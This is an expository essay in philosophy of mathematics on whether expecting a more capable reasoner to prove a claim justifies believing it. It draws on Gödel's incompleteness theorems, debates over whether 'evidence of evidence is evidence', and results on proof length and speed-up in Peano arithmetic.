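# Believing What a More Capable Reasoner Could Prove

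## What does it mean to believe what a better reasoner would prove?

Mathematicians and the people who rely on their work believe claims they have not proved themselves, usually because they trust a proof someone else has written. A harder case is when no written proof exists and a person believes the claim because a more capable reasoner would prove it. That reasoner could be a better mathematician, a faster computer, or the same person after ten more years of study. Whether this is a good reason for belief is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, and also for mathematical logic, because several of its theorems bear on what one reasoner may conclude from another's proofs.

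MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. The definition of π settles whether this digit is odd, and any textbook method for computing π would eventually reach the answer, but nobody can carry the computation that far. The record listed in Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) is 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit is more than 10⁸⁵ times further out.

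The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed a similar case from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person must bet money on a remote digit of π. The standard theory of personal probability requires that person to act on every logical consequence of what he knows. He would therefore have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking thought the same difficulty arose for logical consequences of every kind.

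Uncertainty about tomorrow's rain comes from a lack of observations, but a person who is unsure about a distant digit of π lacks only the time to work it out. LessWrong's online reference entry *Logical Uncertainty* defines this second condition as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. More thought can reduce it without new observations, as *Logical Induction* (2016) points out for a much nearer digit, the 87,653rd.

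### Credence and acceptance

The word "believe" covers two attitudes that need separate treatment. One is credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For MacFie, a person's credence in a mathematical statement encodes the payoffs he would consider acceptable in a bet on it. The natural credence that the remote digit is odd is 0.5. If a reliable source then reveals only that the digit is odd, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 each get a credence of 0.2.

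Acceptance means treating a claim as settled and using it as a premise in reasoning and action. In the philosophical literature, a person can accept a claim without believing it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence while trying the case, though the evidence has convinced her he is guilty. On this account, acceptance implies no particular level of confidence, and a person can choose it for practical reasons. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that a person may reasonably accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant.

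The lawyer's reason is professional and has no bearing on whether her client did it, whereas someone who accepts a theorem because a better reasoner would prove it has a reason that is supposed to bear on whether the theorem is true. Even so, such a reason can be good enough to justify a high credence and still be too weak to justify acceptance. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.95 in each of ten independent conjectures. Her credence that all ten are true should be only about 0.6, yet if she accepts each of them, she will use all ten together in a single argument.

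### Formal systems and proofs

"Would prove" also needs a definition, and logicians define proof within a formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both of which a mechanical procedure can recognize. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A mechanical procedure can therefore check a proof, even though finding it may take exceptional ability.

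The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition, multiplication and the successor operation (written x′, the number after x). Two of them are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we use the second axiom to get 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, then the first to get (0′ + 0)′ = 0″. PA also has the induction scheme, which lets us conclude that every number has a property if 0 has it and x′ has it whenever x does.

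Without induction, the remaining axioms of PA form a weaker system called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. In Q, one can prove that 0 + 1 = 1, that 0 + 2 = 2, and so on for each particular number, but one cannot prove the general law that 0 + x = x for every x. In PA, the law has a short proof by induction. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is stronger than both systems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

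Arithmetic can also express facts about proofs. If we assign a code number to every formula and proof, then "this sequence of formulas is a proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between numbers, which a formula of PA can define. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses that formula to build a sentence meaning "there is a number that codes a proof of φ", abbreviated □φ. The sentences φ and □φ are about different things. If φ is "1 + 1 = 2", for example, then φ is about the sum of two numbers, while □φ is about the existence of a certain string of symbols. In this case, both are true and provable in PA.

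A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Adding "1 + 1 = 3" to PA as an axiom would make it inconsistent, because both 2 = 3 and 2 ≠ 3 would be theorems. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof in it is no evidence that the sentence is true. Logicians write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as "0 is not equal to 0". The system's consistency is then written ¬□⊥, which means that there is no proof of ⊥.

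A system is sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound system is consistent, since a contradiction cannot be true, but a consistent system may still contain false theorems.

### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. In their modern form, the first states that any consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some sentence in its language can be neither proved nor refuted in the system. The second, which requires slightly more arithmetic, states that no such system contains a proof of its own consistency. PA has enough arithmetic for both. Adding axioms does not remove the incompleteness, because the enlarged system, if it is still a consistent formal system, also has unprovable truths. Some weaker theories are complete. One is the theory of addition without multiplication, in which a mechanical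 procedure can decide every question.

The second theorem gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. The system is PA with □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent, added as an axiom. If this system were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which the theorem rules out for a consistent PA. So the new system is consistent if PA is, even though the added axiom is false.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern provability in a particular formal system, and a sentence with no proof in one system always has a proof in some other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misunderstanding to think, as people often do, that Gödel showed some truths cannot be proved at all. For example, the general law 0 + x = x has no proof in Q but is easy to prove in PA, and the consistency of PA can be proved in ZFC but not in PA itself (if PA is consistent). Calling a sentence "unprovable"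 is therefore incomplete unless we name the system. The theorems also don't rule out a convincing argument that a particular system is consistent, as long as the argument draws on something outside that system.

### Three ways to lack a proof

A person who says "I cannot prove it" may be in any of three situations.

A statement may be unproved because nobody has found a proof yet. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one of the notable open conjectures that MacFie cited in 2017. The Dutch mathematicians L. E. J. Brouwer and Arend Heyting, who held that a mathematical statement is true only if a construction establishes it, liked to ask whether the sequence 0123456789 ever occurs in the decimal expansion of π. Many thought that no one might ever know. Computers later found the sequence without the help of any new axiom, and *Brouwer-Heyting sequences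 converge*, a 1998 article by J. M. Borwein, listed six occurrences. Zach notes in *Intuitionists need new examples* that the first is at the 17,387,594,880th digit.

A proof may also exist but be too long for anybody to write out. The remote digit of π seems to be in this position. Its calculation, written out line by line, would be a proof in PA that the digit is odd or a proof that it is even. Every known method needs an impossible number of steps, though a shortcut might exist. Gödel found sentences for which no shortcut within the system is possible. One such sentence, G, is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof in PA shorter than a googolplex of symbols (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If G had a shorter proof, a finite check of that proof would refute G inside PA, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, G is true. G even has a proof in PA, which consists of going through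 every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none of them proves G. But somebody who adds the consistency of PA as an axiom can turn this argument into a proof of ordinary length.

Finally, a sentence may have no proof in the person's own system, however long he searches. For example, somebody who reasons in PA cannot prove that PA is consistent.

A reasoner often cannot tell which of these situations it is in. A machine can list the theorems of PA one after another, so any sentence with a proof will eventually appear, but no machine can decide for every sentence whether it will appear. If a million years of searching produced no proof of the Goldbach conjecture, one might still turn up the following year, or PA might contain no proof at all.

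### Faster reasoners and stronger reasoners

"More capable" can mean faster or stronger. A faster reasoner has the same axioms and rules but more time, memory or skill, and in this sense the computers that found 0123456789 in π were more capable than Brouwer. A stronger reasoner has axioms that let it prove sentences with no proof of any length in the weaker system, as a mathematician who works in ZFC can compared with one who works only in PA. A person's later self could be either, since ten years of study might bring more theorems from the old axioms or a new axiom, and the two changes call for different kinds of trust.

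It is clear what trusting a faster reasoner means. If there is no limit on time, "a faster reasoner could prove φ" means the same as □φ, a claim that is either true or false. Everything the faster reasoner proves follows from axioms that the slower one already uses, so its theorems are true if those axioms are.

The claim that some stronger reasoner could prove φ doesn't by itself support φ, because it doesn't restrict the axioms the reasoner may use. Any sentence has a one-line proof in a system that includes it as an axiom. One reasoner could "prove" the Goldbach conjecture by adopting it as an axiom, and another could "prove" its negation the same way. If the possibility of such a proof were a reason for belief, we would have equal reason to believe every sentence and its negation.

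Requiring the stronger reasoner to be consistent solves only part of the problem. It is enough for the digit of π, because PA proves either that the digit is odd or that it is even, and a consistent system that includes PA cannot prove the opposite. But when PA leaves a sentence undecided, adding either the sentence or its negation to PA gives a consistent system. A reasoner who adds ¬□⊥ to PA and one who adds □⊥ therefore both meet the requirement. Requiring soundness would exclude the wrong one, but a person can apply that test only if he can judge whether the new axioms are true, and he hoped to rely on the better reasoner for that judgment.

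A more modest way to constrain the axioms is to base them on trust a person already has. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes somebody who is convinced that ZFC is sound. That person must also believe that ZFC is consistent, although ZFC contains no proof of it, and can add its consistency as an axiom to get a stronger system, ZFC⁺. For the same reason, they must believe that ZFC⁺ is consistent, and adding that as an axiom gives ZFC⁺⁺, and so on without end. Every system in the series is sound if ZFC is. A skeptic about ZFC gains nothing from this, since the proof in ZFC⁺ that ZFC is consistent just cites the new axiom.

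### Possible grounds for belief

Once the reasoner's axioms are specified, a person without a proof of φ might have several grounds for believing it. He might have a proof of □φ, which shows that a proof of φ exists without producing one. He might trust a whole system, and so believe whatever can be proved in it. That trust cannot in general come from a proof inside the same system. Löb's theorem (1955) makes this limit precise.

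He might instead have learned a pattern from examples. In a passage that MacFie quotes, Gödel considered the proposition that for each n there is a nonzero digit between the nth and the n²th digits of π. He held that its probability approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos asked in reply for which n the probability would pass 0.999, and it is hard to see how Gödel could have answered. *Logical Induction* offers a general method for raising credence in such sentences before they are proved.

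A person might also defer to their later self, believing a claim now because they expect more thought to convince them of it. Sometimes a test can take the place of a proof. If n is a prime number and a is a smaller positive integer, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Someone who tries many random values of a on a very large number and gets a remainder of 1 every time has good reason to think the number is prime, although a few rare composite numbers also pass for almost every choice of a.

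## Is the expectation of a proof evidence for the claim?

Someone who expects a better reasoner to prove φ may feel entitled to believe φ straight away. The philosopher Roger White defended this kind of inference while writing about perception, in a passage that Tal and Comesaña quote in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*. He argued that if we are now justified in believing that we will soon be justified in believing something, then we are already justified in believing it.

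The circularity objection is that expecting a proof of φ often adds no support for φ, because the only available reason to expect one is that φ looks true. A reasoner that never errs will prove φ only if φ is true, so anyone estimating the chance of a proof has to start from her own credence in φ. If she then treats her expectation of a proof as further support for φ, she counts the same considerations twice.

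Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in φ, and a faster reasoner is about to work on the question. The reasoner never errs, and it settles 80% of such questions, regardless of whether the claim is true. The chance that it will prove φ is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. She then learns that the reasoner actually settles 95% of such questions.

| Outcome | Reasoner settles 80% | Reasoner settles 95% |
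|---|---|---|
| φ is true, proof found | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| φ is true, nothing found | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| φ is false, refutation found | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| φ is false, nothing found | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Her credence in φ is the sum of the first two rows, which is 0.6 in both columns. The chance of a proof rises by 0.09, but the whole increase comes from cases in which φ was true anyway and a less able reasoner would have missed the proof. Hearing that the reasoner has settled the question, but not which way, would also leave her credence at 0.6, because the chance of a proof is 60% of the chance of a settled question in both columns (0.48 of 0.80 and 0.57 of 0.95).

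White's inference is right in one respect. Nobody can coherently be more confident that an errorless reasoner will prove φ than that φ is true, so a person who is 90% sure there will be a proof must be at least 90% sure of φ. But she can also restore coherence by lowering her confidence that there will be a proof. She should do this if her only reason to expect one is her view of φ, and that view warrants only 60% confidence.

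### Reasons that do not start from φ

The objection no longer holds when the expectation has some other source, most plainly testimony. Suppose a colleague reports that she has read a proof of φ. She would make such a report 50% of the time if φ were true and 5% of the time if φ were false, because she occasionally misses a mistake. A hearer whose initial credence in φ was 0.6 should raise it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 0.94. If the colleague has seen only a strategy for a proof, her report is weaker evidence, since promising strategies also turn up for false claims. If she would report a strategy 50% of the time for a true claim and 25% of the time for a false one, the same hearer should move from 0.6 to 0.75.

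Philosophers disagree about what entitles hearers to rely on a report. Reductionists hold that hearers need positive reasons that do not come from testimony, and their critics object that people rarely have enough of these. *Evidence of Evidence and Testimonial Reductionism* (2012) answers that we typically do have enough, in the form of evidence about the speaker's evidence. The evidence about the colleague might be her training in the field, or the fact that she has had the manuscript for a month.

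A track record can also support an expectation of proof, but only if it distinguishes proofs from refutations. The 95% in the table counts both as settled questions, so it has no bearing on whether φ is true. Suppose a mathematician has called 50 earlier conjectures provable, and other mathematicians have since proved 45 of them and refuted 5. If she now calls φ provable, her record supports a credence near 0.9 in φ, even for somebody with no view of φ. It supports less if φ belongs to a field she has never worked in. It can also mislead if she called many other conjectures provable that are still open, since false conjectures may be more likely to stay open.

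Proofs and refutations are often not equally easy to find. A single counterexample, which a finite check could confirm, would refute the Goldbach conjecture, but a proof has to cover every even number above 2. The reverse is true of a claim that some number has a rare property, since one example proves it but a refutation has to cover every number. Suppose that a reasoner would prove φ 80% of the time if φ were true, but would refute it only 20% of the time if it were false. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in φ should not change it because of this imbalance alone. But if she then hears that the reasoner has settled the question, and not which way, she should raise her credence to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86.

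### When no proof appears

An imbalance of this kind also makes the absence of a proof informative. Suppose a claim φ has credence 0.6. If φ were true, there would be an 80% chance of a proof by now, and if φ were false, nobody would expect a refutation yet. The prior probability that φ is true and unproved was 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the prior probability that φ is false was 0.4. If no proof has appeared, credence in φ should therefore fall to 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23, so a person who expected a proof because they were fairly confident of φ should now think φ is probably false.

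The result depends heavily on the assumption about refutations. If a false φ would also have had an 80% chance of being refuted by now, the probability that φ is true but unproved is 0.12 and the probability that it is false but unrefuted is 0.08, so credence stays at 0.6. For a claim like the Goldbach conjecture, a counterexample might have had an 80% chance of turning up by now if the claim were false, while nobody expected a proof so soon. The absence of both a proof and a counterexample would then raise credence from 0.6 to about 0.88.

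How much the lack of a proof counts against φ also depends on whether anyone has looked for one. If there is an even chance that nobody has worked on φ, the original figures lower credence only to about 0.47. The 80% is hard to estimate, partly because a true claim may have no proof in the system people are using, like the consistency of PA. In that case, failing to find a proof in that system is no evidence against the claim.

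### Evidence of evidence

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this question since 2007, when Richard Feldman proposed that "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that evidence that there is evidence for p is itself evidence for p. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, quote his example of two detectives, one with evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other with equally good evidence against Righty. Feldman holds that both should suspend judgment when each learns what the other has. *Evidence of Evidence in Epistemic Logic* raises the version of the question closest to an expected proof, which is whether present evidence of future evidence for p is present evidence for p.

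*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson, 2011) gives a counterexample, counting anything that raises a claim's probability as evidence for it. Someone draws a card from a standard deck, and John knows which card it is. We learn only that it is black. This doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and so doubles the probability that John knows it is the ace of spades. That knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the probability of an ace stays at 1/13, because learning that the card is black also rules out the two red aces.

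The same thing can happen with an expected proof. Suppose φ would follow from either of two lemmas (auxiliary results), and a new theorem makes the first lemma more likely while refuting the second. A proof of φ from the first lemma is now more likely to succeed, but φ may be no more likely than before. This reasoning sets aside the standard theory's demand that people act on every logical consequence of what they know. Tal and Comesaña think worries about that demand do not affect examples like Fitelson's.

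Under Feldman's later, weaker version of the principle, anyone with evidence that somebody else has evidence for p must also have some evidence for p, though it may be different evidence. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, show that this version has no counterexamples because it holds for any evidence at all. Anyone who learns E also learns "E or p", and that disjunction supports p. By this standard, the news that it rained in Lisbon is some evidence for the Goldbach conjecture, so the revised principle cannot be used to decide whether an expected proof matters.

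Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, changed the card case so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black now makes it more likely that John has some evidence that it is an ace, but doesn't make it more likely to be an ace. The faster reasoner in the table is a mathematical case of the same kind. Raising its success rate from 80% to 95% makes it more likely to have a proof of φ but doesn't change the probability of φ.

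To exclude such cases, Roche adds a condition called screening-off. Let E be the news and H the claim that somebody has evidence for φ, where E raises the probability of H and H raises the probability of φ. Then E is sure to raise the probability of φ if

P(φ | H and E) ≥ P(φ | H), and P(φ | not-H and E) ≥ P(φ | not-H).

The condition is that E must not count against φ once we know whether H is true. Roche's example is a trusted colleague who is confident that a meeting is at 3:30 today. His confidence does not count against 3:30 whether or not his evidence is strong, so the condition holds and his confidence is evidence for that time. The faster reasoner fails the condition when H is false, because finding no proof is stronger evidence against φ if the reasoner settles 95% of questions than if it settles 80%.

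Tal and Comesaña object that the condition excludes too much. The news that a card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs plainly supports its being an ace, but it fails the second half of the condition, because if the card is not the ace of spades, it must be a jack. A colleague's report that she has read a proof can fail it too. If she is wrong about the proof only when φ is false, then φ must be false if she reports a proof but has not read a correct one.

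### When the evidence is a proof

If H says that somebody has, or will have, a correct proof of φ in a sound system, then H entails φ, and credence in φ divides into two parts:

P(φ) = P(H) + P(φ and not-H).

News that makes a proof more likely therefore supports φ unless the second part falls by at least as much as the first part rises. In the table, the first part rises from 0.48 to 0.57 and the second falls from 0.12 to 0.03.

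Roche's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, a reply to Tal and Comesaña, gives two simpler conditions that apply when the evidence entails the claim. Either is enough. One is that the second part does not fall. The other, which he takes from Kotzen, is that the news makes H more probable than φ was beforehand. The colleague's report meets Kotzen's condition if every true claim she reports comes with a correct proof, because the chance that she has read one is then 0.94, above φ's original 0.6. The faster reasoner does not meet it, because the news leaves the probability of H at 0.57.

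Tal and Comesaña repair the principle differently. They argue that what matters is what evidence exists, whether or not anyone has it. If all the researchers on a question announced that they had found excellent evidence for an answer and then died before sharing it, their announcement would still support that answer. Roche's card case is not a counterexample to this version, because the news makes it more likely that John has conclusive evidence for an ace but no more likely that such evidence exists. They also require that the news not be a defeater, which would cancel the support that the existence of evidence would give. "There is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it did not rain" is a defeater.

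McCutcheon's *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* rejects two earlier counterexamples to this principle, including Roche's, and constructs a new one. A machine draws one of five balls. Balls v, w and x each have a probability of 1/8, y has 1/4 and z has 3/8. Let p be "the ball is v or w", which has a probability of 1/4. Call a true statement good evidence for p if it would raise that probability to at least 2/3. Good evidence exists exactly when the ball is v, w or x, so the probability that it exists is 3/8. We then learn that the ball is w, x or y, which raises the probability that good evidence exists to 1/2. If we also learned that good evidence exists, the probability of p would rise to 1/2, so what we learned about the ball is not a defeater. But on that information alone, the probability of p is still 1/4.

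The good evidence in that example can mislead, since ball x produces it and p is then false. With conclusive evidence, Tal and Comesaña's principle has no exceptions, but it is nearly trivial. As Eder and Brössel point out, nothing can defeat the support that a claim gets from something that entails it, so the condition about defeaters excludes nothing. Since φ entails itself, there is a true statement that entails φ exactly when φ is true, so evidence that conclusive evidence exists is just evidence for φ.

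Eder and Brössel think the principle fails here as well. They argue that learning that a card is a spade supports the existence of conclusive evidence for an ace, though it is irrelevant to whether the card is an ace. But on Tal and Comesaña's definition, such evidence exists only if the card is an ace, and learning the suit leaves the probability of an ace at 1/13. Eder and Brössel propose treating evidence of evidence as information about what some agent knows and how it reasons, and they conclude that only some kinds of it support the claim. The reasoner's success rate is information about an agent, but it does not support φ.

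Requiring a proof of φ in PA is stricter than requiring a true statement that entails φ, because φ may be true but have no proof in PA. The principle also fails if we count only proofs in PA as evidence. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that a remote digit of π is odd. She trusts PA's theorems but is only 80% sure that PA settles questions about such digits, so her credence that there is a proof in PA that the digit is odd is 0.4. When she learns that PA settles all such questions, her credence that this proof exists rises to 0.5, but her credence that the digit is odd stays the same.

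Fitelson limited his objection to inconclusive evidence, and he granted that conclusive evidence of conclusive evidence for p is plausibly conclusive evidence for p. In the equation above, if P(H) is 1, then P(φ) must also be 1. A formal proof of □φ looks like a way to reach that certainty without seeing the proof of φ itself.

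## Is a proof that a proof exists as good as a proof?

Mathematicians usually show that a claim φ has a proof by writing one down. But □φ, the statement that φ has a proof, is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so someone can derive it from general facts about proofs without producing a proof of φ.

If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, the claim that some number codes a proof of φ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation and PA proves the results of finite calculations. The step from □φ to φ is harder to justify. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) describes Parikh's rule, which lets us infer φ once we have proved □φ. The rule adds no theorems to PA as long as PA proves no false claims that some number has a property we could check by calculation. □φ is such a claim, so if PA proves □φ, then □φ is true and φ already had a proof. The rule can still make proofs much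 shorter. But *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (Henk and Pakhomov, 2016) points out that PA does not prove that the rule adds no theorems.

### A sentence with no short proof

Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that a 1971 paper by Parikh described a formula whose shortest PA proof is far longer than the shortest PA proof that the formula is provable. Parikh could make the gap larger than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes exponentials and towers of exponentials.

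To see how this can happen, take Gödel's sentence G and lower its limit from a googolplex of symbols to a googol (10¹⁰⁰). Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence S for which PA proves

S ↔ no PA proof of S has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

S itself has to be short, which rules out PA's basic notation for numbers, in which a googol is a 0 followed by a googol strokes. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, instead builds numbers from their binary digits, and a googol has only 333.

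As with G, S is true if PA is consistent. In that case, S also has a PA proof that rules out every shorter string one at a time. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols, the number of strings to check has more than a googol digits.

A theorem of Pudlak's from 1986 gives shorter proofs. For any m, PA proves that it has no contradiction of up to m symbols, and the proof is no longer than a fixed power of m. PA can define truth for formulas of limited complexity, and the proof uses this definition to show that every line of a proof of up to m symbols is true. S follows from a statement of this kind, so the length of its shortest proof is at most some fixed power of a googol. That proof still has at least a googol symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

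A proof of □S can be short because it does not need to go through the strings. Reasoning in PA, we can argue as follows:

1. If S is false, some string of fewer than a googol symbols is a PA proof of S, so S is provable.
2. If S is true, a check of every string of fewer than a googol symbols would find no proof of S. The record of that check would be a PA proof of S, so S is provable in this case too.

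S is either true or false, so □S follows. The second step relies on a general theorem instead of carrying out the check. Henk and Pakhomov state this theorem for PA and for weaker systems. It establishes that σ → □σ is provable for every existential claim σ, including any claim about the result of a finite calculation.

Replacing the googol with a larger number n barely lengthens this argument. Pudlak gives bounds for a closely related sentence, which says that PA has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Any PA proof of that sentence has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed number above 0. But the shortest proof that the sentence is provable grows only in proportion to the number of digits in n.

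### From □S to S

Suppose that □S is true and S is false. Since S is false, it has a PA proof of fewer than a googol symbols. Checking that proof would refute S in PA, so PA proves ¬S, but □S means that PA also proves S. In symbols,

¬S → □¬S, and (□S and □¬S) → □⊥.

So if PA is consistent, □S implies S. In this example, consistency alone implies S, because if S were false, it would have a proof.

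PA proves the implication □S → S, but every proof is enormously long. If the implication had a short proof, we could combine it with the short proof of □S to get a short proof of S.

We can also assume less than the full consistency of PA. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) gives an argument that if S were false, PA would have both a proof of S with fewer than a googol symbols and a refutation of S no longer than a fixed power of a googol. Together these would form a contradiction of limited length, so it is enough to assume that PA has no contradiction up to that length. We need some assumption of this sort, because a contradiction a little shorter than a googol symbols would give S a proof of fewer than a googol symbols and so make S false. If PA is consistent, it proves the limited assumption, though that proof is again far too long to write out.

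Changing the definition of "provable" doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Henk and Pakhomov describe a formula, constructed by the logician Solomon Feferman, that is true of exactly the theorems of PA, as □ is. PA proves that no contradiction is provable in the sense of Feferman's formula. But PA cannot prove that this formula agrees with □, because it would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense. Anyone who used Feferman's formula would have to assume the agreement instead.

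### Other kinds of sentence

Consistency is enough for S because a finite calculation would refute S if it were false. The same is true of the Goldbach conjecture, which a single counterexample would refute. But no single calculation can refute a false existential claim, since there are infinitely many numbers to rule out. A consistent system can therefore prove a false existential claim.

| Form of φ | Example | What we must assume to get from □φ to φ |
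|---|---|---|
| A finite calculation has a certain result | The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd | Consistency |
| Every number passes a finite check | The Goldbach conjecture | Consistency |
| Some number passes a finite check | PA proves a contradiction (□⊥) | Soundness for existential claims |
| For every number, some number passes a finite check | There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 | Soundness for existential claims |
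| Any other arithmetical claim | There are only finitely many such pairs | Soundness for claims of that form |

The claim about infinitely many pairs of primes needs no more than an existential claim does. If PA proves that there is a pair beyond every number, it also proves that there is one beyond 1,000, beyond 1,001, and so on. Each of these results is existential, and if they are all true, so is the general claim. But "there are only finitely many such pairs" means that beyond some number there are no more pairs, and no finite calculation could confirm or refute that. For arithmetical claims in general, we need the whole soundness scheme, "if φ is provable, then φ". Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, notes that consistency is in effect the special case in which φ is a sentence the system refutes.

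The table takes □φ as true. In practice, we have a PA proof of □φ, and consistency does not guarantee that □φ is true, because it is an existential claim. For example, let U be the consistent but unsound system made by adding □⊥ to PA. U proves that PA contains a contradiction. Since U includes PA, it also proves that U contains a contradiction, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in U. If PA is consistent, so is U, and most of those proofs do not exist. A proof in U that some sentence has a proof in U is therefore no evidence that the second proof exists, and adding Parikh's rule to U would immediately produce a contradiction.

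A direct PA proof of the Goldbach conjecture would be slightly better than a PA proof that the conjecture is provable in PA. If PA is consistent, the direct proof guarantees that the conjecture is true, but the other proof guarantees this only if a direct proof also exists. S is an exception, because the argument from consistency to S never uses □S.

Parikh extended his example to formulas such as □□A and □□□A. The formula □□A means that there is a proof that a proof of A exists, and every further □ adds another existential claim. If we add the consistency of PA as an axiom, we can infer ⊥ from □⊥, but not from □□⊥ unless the enlarged system is itself inconsistent. To exclude □□⊥, we would also have to assume that the enlarged system is consistent.

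### Gödel's speed-up theorem

If we add the consistency of PA as an axiom, S has a short proof. In 1936, Gödel announced a more general result about a sequence of increasingly strong systems. The first is PA, which deals only with numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that for each system and the next one up, and for any computable function f, some theorem of the lower system has a proof of k steps in the higher system but no proof of f(k) steps or fewer in the lower one.

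Buss notes that Gödel never published a proof. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski proved the result for length measured in symbols, as did Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) contains the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps, as Gödel had measured it, in the usual notation with addition and multiplication.

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument, which Pudlak presents, also covers the case where we add only the consistency of PA, written ¬□⊥. Suppose some computable function f did limit how much this axiom can shorten proofs. We could then decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem of U:

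1. U is PA with □⊥ added, so U proves φ exactly when PA proves "¬□⊥ or φ".
2. When ¬□⊥ is an axiom, "¬□⊥ or φ" follows from it in one step. The length of that proof is easy to calculate from φ.
3. By applying f to this length, we get a limit on how long the shortest PA proof of "¬□⊥ or φ" could be, if it has one. We check every string up to that limit, and the search tells us whether U proves φ.

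But no mechanical procedure can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent formal system that includes PA. So no such f exists, and trusting PA to be consistent makes some proofs shorter by more than any computable factor.

The argument does not assume that the new axiom is true. Any axiom that PA does not prove gives this kind of speed-up, including the false axiom □⊥ if PA proves no false existential claims. So a large speed-up is no reason to believe the axiom that produces it. Some theorems of PA have very short proofs in U, but U also proves falsehoods, and we cannot tell from a short proof in U whether the sentence proved is a theorem of PA or a falsehood.

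Most known examples of sentences with only very long proofs, like S, are artificial. Harvey Friedman found a more natural one, a statement about finite trees that has a short proof in second-order arithmetic. Its shortest proof in PA is longer than a tower of exponents of a thousand 2s. Pudlak considers how the speed-up could apply to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Even if somebody showed that it had no proof of practical length in set theory, adding the consistency of set theory as an axiom might make a short proof possible.

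### Waiting for the long proof

Someone who relies on PA and has the short proof of □S could accept S now or regard it as unproved until somebody finishes the long check.

The best reason to accept it now is that she already knows how the check would end. Either it would find no short proof of S, and S would be true, or it would find one, and PA would be inconsistent. She has no reason to wait for the check unless she takes the second possibility seriously, and in that case she should also doubt everything else she has proved in PA. Weaver describes a machine in this position, which must carry out an unfeasible computation "whose result is known in advance" before it can act. A real check would also be less reliable than the short argument. A computer that made only one mistake in every 10³⁰ symbols would still make about 10⁷⁰ mistakes in a googol symbols.

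The best reason to wait for the long check is that it assumes less. Going through the strings one at a time requires only Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has no induction axioms. As Henk and Pakhomov note, Q proves every true existential claim, and the result of a finite search can be put in that form. The short argument needs the assumption that PA, with all its induction axioms, leads to no contradiction of the relevant length. The search would therefore give someone who accepted Q but doubted induction good reason to believe S, while the short argument would not.

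Parikh had a related doubt about very large numbers, such as those that exponentiation quickly produces and nobody could reach by counting. Buss quotes his view that conventional mathematics contains "a large element of phantasy", which one could sensibly reject. Someone who shares this view might deny that a string of symbols too long to write down is a proof, and then □S would not show that S has a proof in any sense they care about.

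A person who relies on PA has neither doubt. If someone gave her a complete PA proof of S, she would believe S because she thinks that what PA proves about such matters is true. For claims like S or the Goldbach conjecture, this amounts to thinking that PA is consistent. No line of the long proof uses that assumption, but she would use it in taking the proof as a reason to believe S. In the short argument, it is an explicit premise, which PA cannot prove. Accepting PA may or may not commit her to that premise, but she can hardly reject it and still treat PA proofs as reasons for belief.

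If her credence that PA is consistent is 0.999, her credence in S should be at least 0.999, because consistency implies S. It should be slightly higher, since S would also be true if the shortest contradiction in PA were long enough. The complete search could therefore raise her credence by no more than 0.001.

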